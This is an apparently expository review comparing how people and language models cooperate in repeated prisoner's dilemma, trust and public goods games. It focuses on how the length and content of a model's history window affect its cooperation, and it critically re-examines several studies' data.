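
The same pattern appears in a much larger set of data. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. It estimates how first-round cooperation would change if the continuation probability rose from 0.105 to 0.895 with payoffs held fixed. Cooperation would rise from 49% to 62% in people's first game, from 30% to 69% in their seventh, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. The last estimate rests on less data because fewer of the experiments lasted for 15 games. People seem to need practice before the prospect of future rounds has much effect on them.

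The rules "always defect" and "tit for tat" together accounted for 80% of the data from the later games in the 2011 experiment. According to Kasberger and colleagues, the survey found that tit for tat and grim trigger are the most common cooperative rules, and that people rarely play win-stay lose-shift. So without noise, people mostly use rules they can follow by seeing only one past round.

### When moves go wrong

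People take more past rounds into account when they know that some defections are accidents. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated games in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Players knew how often this happened and were told when it happened to their own choice, but they couldn't tell whether the other player had meant to defect. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

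Fudenberg and colleagues measured two kinds of tolerance. A player is lenient if they keep cooperating right after the other player's first defection. A player is forgiving if they go back to cooperating after they have started to punish. The results below are for the games with the highest return on cooperation, where a cooperator gave up 2 points to give the other player 8.

| Chance that a move is reversed | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
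|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation rate** | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| **Lenient responses** | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| **Forgiving responses** | 19% | 47% | 32% |

When the noise level was 1/16, people were much more tolerant of defection than without noise, and cooperation didn't fall. At 1/8, they were still more tolerant than without noise, but cooperation dropped to 59%. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that people were more tolerant at 1/16 than at 1/8 and left the reason open. In a questionnaire afterwards, many players said they had kept cooperating after a first defection because they assumed it was an error.

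A player who retaliates only after a second defection must remember more than one round. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 rules best described people's choices. They estimated that about two-thirds of people used rules based on more than one past round when there was noise, compared with about a quarter when there was none. Common ones included tit for two tats and versions of grim trigger in which punishment starts only after two or three consecutive rounds with a defection.

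They found no sign of win-stay lose-shift, even in the games where it was an equilibrium. They also questioned the evidence for it in Wedekind and Milinski's 1996 experiment. Win-stay lose-shift requires players to cooperate after mutual defection, but players in that experiment rarely did, so a rule like grim trigger fits them better. Wedekind and Milinski's 1998 experiment also relies on identifying win-stay lose-shift from people's moves, so its labels may be unreliable.

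Camerer and colleagues repeated the noise experiment from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in a 2016 replication project. FORRT's atlas lists the replication as successful, meaning that it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

These results are compatible with the lower cooperation that Ma and colleagues found with a window of 4. Ma and colleagues controlled how much history people could see, while Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how much they used. Players in the noise experiment also had a reason to excuse a defection, since their partner might not have chosen it. Ma and colleagues' students had no such reason, because the computer carried out every move as chosen, so a second or third visible defection was more evidence that their partner was uncooperative.

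### A person's memory and a model's transcript

The on-screen record in Ma and colleagues' experiment is the closest human counterpart to a language model's history window, because it was exact, had a fixed length, and held what the experimenters chose. In the other experiments, people's use of the past also depended on what they had noticed and retained. Ma and colleagues cite a common estimate that working memory holds about four to seven items. A player in round 80 may therefore remember the last few moves, one or two betrayals, and a general impression of the other player.

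A model with a window of 80 receives every one of those moves word for word, however old, although it may not give them equal weight. Forgetting may help people to cooperate, because nobody can retaliate for a defection they no longer remember. None of these experiments tested that directly. Ma and colleagues' result gives it some support, but only for windows of up to four encounters, and Fudenberg and colleagues tested no rule under which a player forgives only after a long punishment. Neither experiment can establish what people would do with an exact record of 80 rounds.

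People also learn across games. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, students were 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had, even though they were now playing someone else. A model with fixed weights and a fresh prompt retains nothing from its last game. In that respect it resembles a person playing for the first time, although its training data may include a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma.

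With the payoffs and 99% continuation probability that Liu and colleagues used, grim trigger earns more than constant defection if there is at least about a 1% chance that the opponent is also playing grim trigger. Experienced people would probably cooperate a lot under those conditions, though the highest continuation probability in the survey was 95%. Inexperienced people respond much less to such incentives, and some models may hardly respond at all. Kasberger and colleagues found that ChatGPT cooperated about as much as people do at middling payoffs and continuation probabilities, but changing either had little effect on how much it cooperated.

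People and models also have different incentives. The students in New York and the players in the noise experiment were paid according to their points, earning an average of $26 and $22 respectively. A model gets no money, so only its training and the prompt can lead it to choose moves that earn more points.

The jump in cooperation between history windows of 0 and 1 doesn't reliably appear in language models either, since Mistral-7B cooperated most of the time without seeing any history, unlike the students Ma and colleagues studied.

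## Language models against scripted opponents

In self-play, each player's moves change the history that the other sees and responds to. An opponent that always defects doesn't respond to the model's moves, so any change in cooperation when the model sees more past rounds comes from the model alone.

When the opponent's script is known, researchers can also compare the model's play with the strategy that would earn the most. Some scripts ignore the model's moves, for example by always cooperating, always defecting or tossing a coin, so the model earns the most against them by defecting in every round. Tit for tat and grim trigger respond to the model's moves, so cooperating with them earns more if the game is likely enough to continue.

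Researchers have used this design since 2023, and it is still common. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, has a model play ten rounds each against tit for tat, a coin-tosser, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. (Its program records a defection if it can't extract a valid move after one retry, so garbled answers would lower the measured cooperation rate.)

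### GPT-4 after a single defection

The 2023 preprint by Akata and colleagues covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers five models: GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Besides playing each other, the models played ten-round games against three scripted opponents. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0.

| Model | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent defects in round 1 only | Opponent always defects |
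|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| **Claude 2** | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| **text-davinci-003** | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| **text-davinci-002** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Llama 2** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 cooperated in the first round of all three games. In two of them the opponent defected in that round, and GPT-4 then defected in the remaining nine, even though one of those opponents cooperated throughout them. The grim trigger strategy would have made the same moves in all three games.

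GPT-4 earned 90 points by refusing to forgive the opponent that defected once, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. But it earned only 80 against the unconditional cooperator, when defecting in every round would have earned 100, so it wasn't simply maximising its points.

Akata and colleagues checked whether their prompt had caused this behaviour. They reordered and renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and ran longer games. Across the versions with different labels and currencies, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds, except in two versions that used coins. They also told GPT-4 that the opponent would defect once and then always cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, so a failure to notice the opponent's return to cooperation doesn't explain its behaviour.

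GPT-4 did start cooperating again after the defection when the prompt said that the other player could make mistakes. People in the noise experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues were also more tolerant when they knew that some defections were accidents. Against an opponent that will cooperate regardless, though, GPT-4 earns 2 points fewer per round by cooperating than it would by defecting.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. In one condition, GPT-4 had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. This slightly increased mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but made no clear difference to people's scores.

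### More history, more cooperation, fewer points

GPT-4 could see every past round in these games, so they didn't test the effect of a shorter or longer window of history. Fontana and colleagues varied the window in 100-round games played by Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The models' opponents cooperated with a fixed probability in each round. This probability ranged from 0 to 1 across games, and the researchers repeated each game 100 times.

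The window length was chosen by testing Llama 2 against an opponent that always defects, because a model that has recognised such an opponent has no reason to cooperate. Llama 2 cooperated at first and settled into defection within about 5 to 10 rounds. With a window of 10 rounds, it kept defecting until the end. When it was given the full record instead, its cooperation soon began to rise again and approached 100% after round 50.

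Each time Llama 2 cooperated in those late rounds, it earned 0 points instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting, and its opponent earned 5 points instead of 1. If Llama 2 cooperated throughout the last 50 rounds, it lost 50 points and gave 200 extra points to an opponent that never cooperated. The longer history raised cooperation but made Llama 2's play worse, so a higher cooperation rate isn't always a sign of better play. In self-play, where the other player might reciprocate, the same rise could benefit both players.

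The other two models showed no difference between a window of 10 and the full record. Llama 3 kept defecting, while GPT-3.5 moved towards defection much more slowly and levelled off at a cooperation rate of about 20%.

Even Llama 2's early switch to defection may depend on the set-up. In the ten-round games run by Akata and colleagues, Llama 2 never defected, even against the opponent that always defected. The two experiments used different payoffs, labels, temperatures and prompts, and any of these could explain the difference.

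### Did Llama 2 misread the record?

Fontana and colleagues suggest two reasons for Llama 2's return to cooperation. One is a general preference for positive concepts, which would favour an action called "Cooperate". The other is difficulty extracting useful information from a long prompt.

The researchers had tested the models' comprehension separately. In three games of 100 rounds against an opponent that chose each move by coin toss, they asked the model questions about the prompt in every round. Some questions were about the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player could get in one round. Others were about what a player had done or earned in a particular earlier round, or about a player's running totals. The questions about particular rounds covered every round so far, so by the end of a game they went back 99 rounds. Most accuracy scores were between 80% and 100%.

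Given these scores, Llama 2 could probably find moves in a long log. The running totals in the prompt should have made the opponent even easier to recognise. With the full record, the totals by round 60 against an unconditional defector would have been 59 defections and no cooperation.

But the scores don't rule out misreading. They are averages over whole games, so performance could have been worse in later rounds. Fontana and colleagues also revised the prompt until Llama 2 did well on the questions, and looking up a move on request is easier than working out, unprompted, what a hundred moves imply for the next one. A model could correctly answer that the opponent defected in round 37 and still fail to use that fact when choosing its own move.

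More direct evidence on this gap comes from newer models. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of games, the models played repeatedly against opponents that chose between two actions with fixed, hidden probabilities. The payoffs varied from game to game, and the models could see the full history. The researchers obtained estimates of those probabilities by asking the model directly and by training simple statistical classifiers, called probes, to read them from the model's internal activations.

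The internal estimates were more accurate than the stated ones, but they were influenced too much by the first and most recent rounds. The models' revisions to them also departed further from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, as a game went on. Even so, Sobotka and colleagues calculated that choosing the best action given the internal estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. These models therefore lost points partly because they did not act on information they already had.

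The excessive influence of early rounds could also explain Llama 2's behaviour. The full record always included the opening rounds, in which Llama 2 had cooperated, whereas a 10-round window would have dropped them by about round 20. Seeing those rounds could have moved Llama 2 back towards cooperation. Fontana and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because widening the window changed both the length of the record and which of Llama 2's own moves it contained.

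### Forgiveness and retaliation

Besides measuring cooperation rates, Fontana and colleagues scored the models on several traits. A player is "nice" if it isn't the first to defect, "retaliatory" if it defects right after an unprovoked defection, and "forgiving" if it resumes cooperating once its opponent does. Tit for tat has all three traits. None of the three models showed all three against any of the opponents.

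Llama 2 rarely cooperated with opponents that cooperated in 40% of rounds or fewer, but its cooperation rose steeply once they cooperated in more than about 60%. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually. It cooperated in 20–40% of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and didn't cooperate in every round even with one that never defected. Both models became more forgiving as their opponents became more cooperative.

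Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with every opponent that ever defected, and almost always with the one that never did. These opponents never retaliate, so defecting instead of cooperating gains a player 1 point when the opponent defects and 2 points when the opponent cooperates. Fontana and colleagues call Llama 3's play exploitative, but it rarely defected against the opponent it could have gained the most by exploiting.

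GPT-4, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are now mainly of historical interest. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models played against 13 scripted opponents. They saw the full record of play and knew that most games, including the prisoner's dilemma, would last ten rounds. The table shows some of the models' cooperation rates after the other player cooperated or defected, and Affonso's label for each model.

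| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.8% | 0.4% | Grudge-holder |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 10.5% | 2.8% | Unconditional defector |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
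| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

The models responded differently to cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always reciprocated, while GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what the other player did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, which is hard to explain as a strategy.

The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less convincing. Affonso bases it on how often a model cooperates immediately after a defection, but both tit for tat and grim trigger would score 0% on that measure. The two strategies differ in what they do once the opponent cooperates again, and the table combines those rounds with rounds before any defection. GPT-4.1 cooperated after defection less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet Affonso classifies only the latter as a grudge-holder.

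The rates also combine several cooperation games and all opponents, including those that always defect. A model that rightly stops cooperating with such an opponent adds many unforgiving responses to its total, even if it would forgive a single defection by a cooperative partner. Affonso ran only one trial of each game against each opponent for the nine frontier models, so small differences between these models mean little.

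### When the record fits several opponents

A model that reads every move correctly can also be unable to tell which opponent it faces. Suppose an agent with a window of 10 has just played ten rounds of mutual defection. An unconditional defector would have produced this record, and so would grim trigger or tit for tat if the agent had defected earlier. The earlier rounds that might have shown which one it was are no longer visible. The agent could restore mutual cooperation with tit for tat by cooperating for one round, but would only lose points by doing so against the other two.

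*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), by Rajarshi Das, Parijat Dube and others, reports that a reasoning model made this kind of mistake. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five scripts. The prompt showed the last ten rounds but didn't name the game or the opponent's rule. At each point in the model's written reasoning, the researchers measured the probabilities it assigned to different opponents and to each action.

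In some games against tit for tat, the model identified the opponent and tended to cooperate. In the others, mutual defections built up in the record, and the model increasingly mistook its opponent for an unconditional defector and kept defecting. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds in which its final identification was wrong, the model had identified tit for tat earlier in its reasoning. Its confidence grew during a game whether or not it was right.

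Against an opponent that always cooperated, the growing record of past rounds led the model to cooperate less and earn more. In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds, defected in round 8 and never cooperated again. Across these games, it usually identified the opponent by rounds 11 to 20 and then defected. Llama 2 instead cooperated more and earned less when it had the full record against an opponent that always defected.

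The model sometimes played well without identifying its opponent correctly. It recognised the coin-tosser only 26% of the time, but its average probability of choosing the best action was 87%, because it tended to defect when unsure. The same tendency was harmful against grim trigger, which never cooperates again after one defection.

Das, Dube and their colleagues didn't vary the length of the history window. A longer window might have helped against tit for tat by keeping the early cooperation visible, whereas Llama 2 played better with a short one. The best length may therefore depend on the opponent as well as the model.

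An opponent that switches strategies partway through a game can test whether a model discards outdated evidence. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used such opponents in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, but their evidence is weak. They don't name the models they tested, and they compared them with only ten people. Their introduction also describes the models as slower to adapt than people, but their results report the opposite, with models adapting in 3.7 rounds on average and people in 5.4.

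### A defection followed by an apology

Experimenters can control the interaction history even more tightly by writing the previous round themselves. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, studied models' strategies by specifying the outcome of the previous round. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, used the same approach to study what happens after an apology. Two copies of a model received the outcome of a round they hadn't played. Each decided whether to apologise and could send a message of up to 30 words. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both chose their next move, so neither faced a scripted opponent.

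The table shows how often the two agents cooperated after one had defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

| Model | Agent that defected and apologised | Agent that had cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 76% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 46% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 48% | 21% |

Cooperation rates were lower when the defecting copy of Claude didn't apologise, at 41% for the defector and 46% for the other agent. Apologies may not have caused the difference, because Claude chose when to apologise, and whatever led it to do so may also have led it to cooperate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, so there were too few cases without an apology for a useful comparison. After mutual defection, Mistral showed the opposite pattern, cooperating 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't.

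In Affonso's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after only 0.4% of defections. Here, the wronged copy of Gemini cooperated 46% of the time after an apology. The experiments differed in more than the apology. Affonso's models had been told when the game would end, and some of their opponents had defected many times, so neither figure alone shows how forgiving Gemini is.

Ufeoshi and colleagues also varied how much history the agents saw. In their "no-memory" condition, the prompt contained only the outcome of the latest round, a history window of 1. In another condition, it also contained the outcome of the round before and whether each agent had apologised in that round, a window of 2.

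In trials where its opponent had just defected against it, Mistral cooperated much more often with a window of two rounds than with a window of one. With a window of 1, both agents apologised and then defected in all 30 trials. With a window of 2, both cooperated in 103 of 480 trials (21.5%). Almost all of these were among the 120 trials in which the added round showed mutual cooperation, and the longer window hardly helped when that round contained a defection.

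## Experiments that change what the agent remembers

In the trust game that Liu and colleagues ran in self-play, five models cooperated in 29–51% of their choices with a window of 2, but in only 2–35% with a window of 80. The difference could come from the extra text or from the old defections in it. To find out which, experimenters have rewritten part of the record, given players in the same game different windows, and cut the record partway through a game.

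### Replacing old rounds with invented cooperation

Liu and colleagues replaced part of the history in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Both agents always saw 80 rounds, of which the latest X were real and the rest invented, so the whole record was real when X was 80. With X = 2, an agent in round 300 read 78 invented rounds, followed by the two players' real moves in rounds 298 and 299.

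The table gives cooperation rates in percent, averaged over three runs of 500 rounds.

| Real rounds (X) | Gemma | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 84.0 | 36.3 | 97.4 | 87.9 | 45.4 |
| **5** | 73.2 | 31.9 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 37.9 |
| **10** | 46.0 | 26.4 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| **20** | 24.8 | 18.4 | 53.8 | 45.6 | 29.8 |
| **40** | 10.6 | 13.5 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 28.5 |
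| **60** | 8.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 30.1 |
| **70** | 11.3 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 32.7 |
| **75** | 9.5 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 33.2 |
| **78** | 9.9 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 34.8 |
| **80 (all real)** | 9.5 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 34.8 |

With X = 2, every model cooperated more than it did with the real record. Cooperation rose from under 10% to at least 84% for Gemma and the two Llama models. The effect shrank as the share of real rounds grew. At X = 40, half the record still showed only cooperation, yet Gemma and Llama-4-Scout cooperated only about 11% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B's rates in the middle of the table are unreliable because its three runs differed widely. At X = 40, their standard deviation was 35 percentage points, which was larger than their average.

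Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of the record, rather than its length, lowers cooperation. The record had 80 rounds in every row, so a model that simply handled long prompts badly would have done equally badly in all of them. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, and these models can still cooperate when a long record is friendly.

The test does not show whether a bad record does more harm when it is longer. It also changed two things at once by removing real rounds, many of them with defections, and adding evidence of a cooperative partner. An ordinary short window only removes old rounds, so it makes a useful comparison.

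| What the agent saw | Gemma | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 real rounds** | 51% | 29% | 51% | 45% | 38% |
| **2 real, 78 invented** | 84% | 36% | 97% | 88% | 45% |
| **10 real rounds** | 32% | 9% | 33% | 21% | 39% |
| **10 real, 70 invented** | 46% | 26% | 66% | 71% | 33% |

The first two rows show that the invented rounds raised cooperation by more than hiding old defections did. Gemma and the Llama models cooperated 33 to 47 percentage points more with the invented rounds than with a plain window of 2, which only drops the old rounds. The other two models cooperated about 8 points more. For Llama-3.3-70B, dropping the old rounds accounts for roughly half of the rise from 7% to 97%, and the invented cooperation accounts for the rest.

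Mistral is an exception. With 10 real rounds, adding 70 invented rounds of cooperation lowered its cooperation rate from 39% to 33%. With 40 real rounds, adding 40 invented ones lowered it from 38% to 29%. The longer history itself may have reduced Mistral's cooperation, or Mistral may have taken advantage of a partner that looked trusting.

More basically, the result also may not be evidence of a flaw. An agent has good reason to expect more cooperation if it sees its partner cooperate 78 times, and more defection if it sees dozens of defections. Responding in kind is reciprocity. Defecting after a bad record is a mistake only if the partner would have gone back to cooperating, and the experiment didn't measure that.

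The design also makes it hard to tell why the agents cooperated more. The invented rounds showed the agent cooperating, so a model that continued its own pattern would have produced the same result as one that reciprocated. Both agents also read altered records. When one cooperated, the other saw that move in its real rounds, so a small change in each agent could grow into a large change for the pair.

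### A closer test of content, and a cleaner one

Liu and colleagues also compared two kinds of invented record in the traveler's dilemma, where only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In one, both players claimed 5 in every round. In the other, the researchers drew claims from the actual distribution of claims, then changed 3s to 2s and 4s to 5s, so the record mixed full defection with full cooperation.

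With 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after the purely cooperative record and 3% after the mixed one. Mistral's rates were 52% and 29%. Both records were 80 rounds long, so length can't explain these gaps. This is better evidence than the trust game provides that content matters, but only for these two models, because the Llama models cooperated almost 100% of the time with either record.

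Gemma cooperated 99% of the time after the cooperative record and 94% after the mixed one, compared with 35% when all 80 rounds were real. So adding invented rounds raised Gemma's cooperation rate even when some of them contained defections. The recoding might explain this, because turning 4s into 5s can put more full cooperation into the record than the agents produced.

A cleaner test of history length would hold the defections fixed and change only the number of rounds. Experimenters could keep the number of defections constant in one set of games and their share constant in another, because one defection is 20% of a 5-round record but just over 1% of an 80-round one. They would also need to control how recent the defections were and which player made them.

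Testing whether a long memory is a flaw requires a different control. The opponent could be a script that plays tit for tat, and the last few rounds could be the same in every condition, so that returning to cooperation always earns the same number of points. The experimenters would add or remove old defections only in the agent's record. An agent that stopped cooperating because of defections from 60 rounds ago would lose points, and the loss couldn't come from the opponent reacting to an altered record.

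### Giving players different windows

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that had a window of 2 with copies of the same model that had a window of 80. The table gives cooperation rates in the trust game. The last two columns are for the two players in the mixed pair.

| Model | Both have 2 | Both have 80 | Mixed pair, window of 2 | Mixed pair, window of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 51.2% | 9.5% | 38.0% | 17.7% |
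| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 28.7% | 3.4% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 52.1% | 6.1% | 32.2% | 12.9% |
| **Llama-4-Scout-17B** | 45.2% | 2.0% | 32.3% | 4.2% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 37.8% | 34.8% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

In every mixed pair, the player with the long window cooperated less than its partner, by 10 to 28 points. Liu and colleagues call this player a "grudge-holder" and blame it for the breakdown of trust. Their explanation has some support, because for every model the mixed pair's overall cooperation rate was slightly closer to that of the pair with two long windows. But in all the models except Mistral, the long-window player cooperated 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as it did with another long-window player. The short-window player cooperated less than it did with another short-window player. Both players seem to have adjusted to their partner, which a player with a fixed grudge wouldn't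 do.

The roles in the trust game could also account for part of the gap. Player 1 always had the short window and Player 2 the long one, and Liu and colleagues don't report the reverse arrangement. In one sample of Gemma's reasoning, Player 1 considers the 20 points it could win by defecting against a cooperator. If Player 1 always had that role, Player 2 would earn 10 by cooperating with a cooperator but nothing by cooperating with a defector, compared with 6 and 4 for defecting. When Player 1 cooperates with probability p, Player 2's expected points in a single round are

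$$\text{cooperate: } 10p \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 6p + 4(1-p)$$

Player 2 does better by cooperating only if the other player cooperates more than half the time (p > 0.5). In the mixed pairs, no short-window player cooperated that often, so Player 2 had a reason to defect regardless of the length of its own window. Swapping the two players' windows would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

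The three-player public goods game avoids this problem because every player has the same payoffs. The table shows the group's cooperation rate as long-window agents replace short-window ones.

| Model | Three short | Two short, one long | One short, two long | Three long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 64.5% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 50.7% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 47.4% | 28.2% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
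| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| **Llama-4-Scout-17B** | 82.6% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 45.8% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 76.3% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 50.8% |

Liu and colleagues describe distrust as spreading from long-window agents to the rest of the group. Mistral's results fit this account, since its cooperation rate falls with each additional long-window agent. GPT-OSS-20B's results also fit, apart from a small rise at the end. That rise is probably noise, because the standard deviation for three long-window agents is 22 points and the preprint's main results show only 5.2% cooperation in what appears to be the same set-up. Gemma's rate hardly changes until all three agents have long windows, and Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperates in every group.

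The Llama-4-Scout results contradict the contagion account, because both mixed groups cooperated more than either uniform group. In the group with one short-window agent, the two long-window agents contributed 90% of the time, about twice the rate of agents in the all-long-window group. The short-window agent may have kept the group cooperating by continuing to contribute after others had stopped. The difference could also be due to chance, because the three runs with only long-window agents had a standard deviation of 24 points.

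In groups of one short-window agent and two long-window agents, the short-window agent contributed 38% of the time when the model was GPT-OSS-20B, and the long-window agents contributed 5% of the time. For Mistral, the figures were 71% and 49%. These gaps are better evidence that the window affects cooperation than the trust game results are, because payoffs in this game don't depend on a player's role. However, they don't separate the effect of the window's length from the effect of its content.

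The lone short-window agent earned less than its partners because it forgave them. Everyone gets the same share of the common pool, so a player who keeps its point earns 1 point more that round than a player who contributes. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was about 0.33 points a round, while full cooperation earns each player only 0.5 points more than no cooperation.

### Cutting the record in the middle of a game

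*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that has stopped cooperating starts again when its record of the game gets shorter. GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each played 20-round games against an opponent that always defected, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. After 14 rounds, the researchers cut the agent's record to its last 3 or last 7 rounds, removed the opponent's defections from it, or left it unchanged as a control.

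In half of the runs, the agents never saw any history, so there was none to cut. The last two columns separate these runs from the others.

| Change after 14 rounds | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change in points, history visible | Change in points, no history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (control)** | 25.2% | 19.8% | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| **Opponent's defections removed** | 26.9% | 21.9% | −4.2 | −6.0 |
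| **Last 3 rounds kept** | 24.9% | 20.5% | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| **Last 7 rounds kept** | 25.5% | 18.4% | −9.2 | −4.9 |

Monoli and colleagues report that shortening the agents' memory never restored cooperation and that the shortest memory produced the sharpest drop. The first claim is correct, but cooperation fell in the control games too. The second is wrong by their own figures, which show that the overall drop was largest (7.0 points) when the agents kept 7 rounds and smallest (4.4 points) when they kept only 3.

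The differences between the cuts are tiny. Of the 288 moves after the cut in each condition, the agents cooperated in 57 in the control games and in 63, 59 and 53 in the other three conditions. In the runs without history, where the four conditions were effectively identical, the changes still ranged from −0.7 to −6.0 points. Chance can therefore produce differences as large as those the experiment was designed to detect.

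Where the agents could see history, the decline was smaller after each of the three cuts than in the control games, and smallest when the researchers removed the defections. This pattern runs opposite to the paper's headline claim, though the differences could again be due to chance.

Much of the decline also comes from including the first round in the average before the cut. Agents with visible history all cooperated in that round, before they had seen a defection, and then in only about 10% of rounds until the cut. The first round raises the average before the cut by about 6 points, so the comparison would have shown a drop of about that size even if the agents had kept cooperating in 10% of rounds after the cut. The actual drop averaged 7.6 points.

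Cutting the record to 3 rounds unsurprisingly failed to restore cooperation, because defecting is the best reply to an opponent that always defects. The shortened record also still showed the opponent defecting in every round.

Removing the defections should have emptied the log against this opponent and made the game look new, and in new games these agents always cooperated. But Monoli and colleagues describe the history as only briefly cleared, so new defections may soon have refilled it. In half of the runs, the agents also wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt after the log was cut and could still include their own advice to defect.

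Monoli and colleagues think these reflections kept the agents defecting. When the researchers removed the opponent's defections, cooperation fell by 9.3 points in runs with reflections and by 0.8 in runs without them. But the control games, where the researchers removed nothing, had a similar gap, with cooperation falling by 7.8 points with reflections and 2.9 without. Reflections may make agents less cooperative as a game goes on, but the experiment doesn't establish that they kept cooperation from recovering.

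These results are consistent with the higher cooperation that Liu and colleagues found with short windows. Their agents had a short window from the start and a partner that could reciprocate. Two such agents begin with no defections on record, and a stray defection drops out of the window after two rounds. An agent whose window shrinks only after cooperation has collapsed still sees the most recent defections, which are often reason enough to defect again. Under the strict rule from the theory section, for example, two players who are already defecting would keep defecting if their windows shrank from 80 rounds to 2. So a short window might prevent a collapse but not reverse one. Cutting the record partway through a self-play game would test this directly, since the partner could respond to a renewed offer of cooperation.

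### Summaries and selective forgetting

Besides giving the agent a full or short transcript, a program could summarise old rounds, delete some of them, or use retrieval, which means searching the stored record and adding only the relevant parts to the prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest all three as possible remedies but leave them to future work.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tested summaries that supplement the transcript. Pairs of agents played ten-round games and saw their history as a table or as sentences, with or without a list of statistics such as each player's cooperation rate and total points. The experimenters ran each version 30 times with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

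Only GPT-5.2 showed statistically significant differences, and they were small. It cooperated 6.2 points less when the history was written in sentences than when it was in a table, and adding statistics to the table lowered its cooperation by 1.3 points. Adding statistics to the table raised Gemini's cooperation by 10.7 points, but the difference wasn't significant. Ten rounds are easy to read in full, and every agent still had the transcript, so these results can't show what would happen if a summary replaced 80 rounds of moves.

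An agent can also write its own notes. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied a donation game, in which players can give up some of their own payoff to help others and can gossip about them. In one test, the researchers removed the module that stored the agents' reflections, leaving them only their current observations and past messages. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B then defected every time, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode still cooperated almost 100% of the time.

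The paper's explanation is that weaker reasoners need the notes and stronger ones don't. Reasoning ability can't fully explain the results, though, because GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both small models, also cooperated more than 90% of the time without notes. Notes supported cooperation for at least some models, whereas the reflections in Monoli and colleagues' games were associated with less cooperation. The partners' behavior may explain this difference, since an agent facing a constant defector has good reason to write itself a warning, while one whose partners cooperate can write down a reason to continue.

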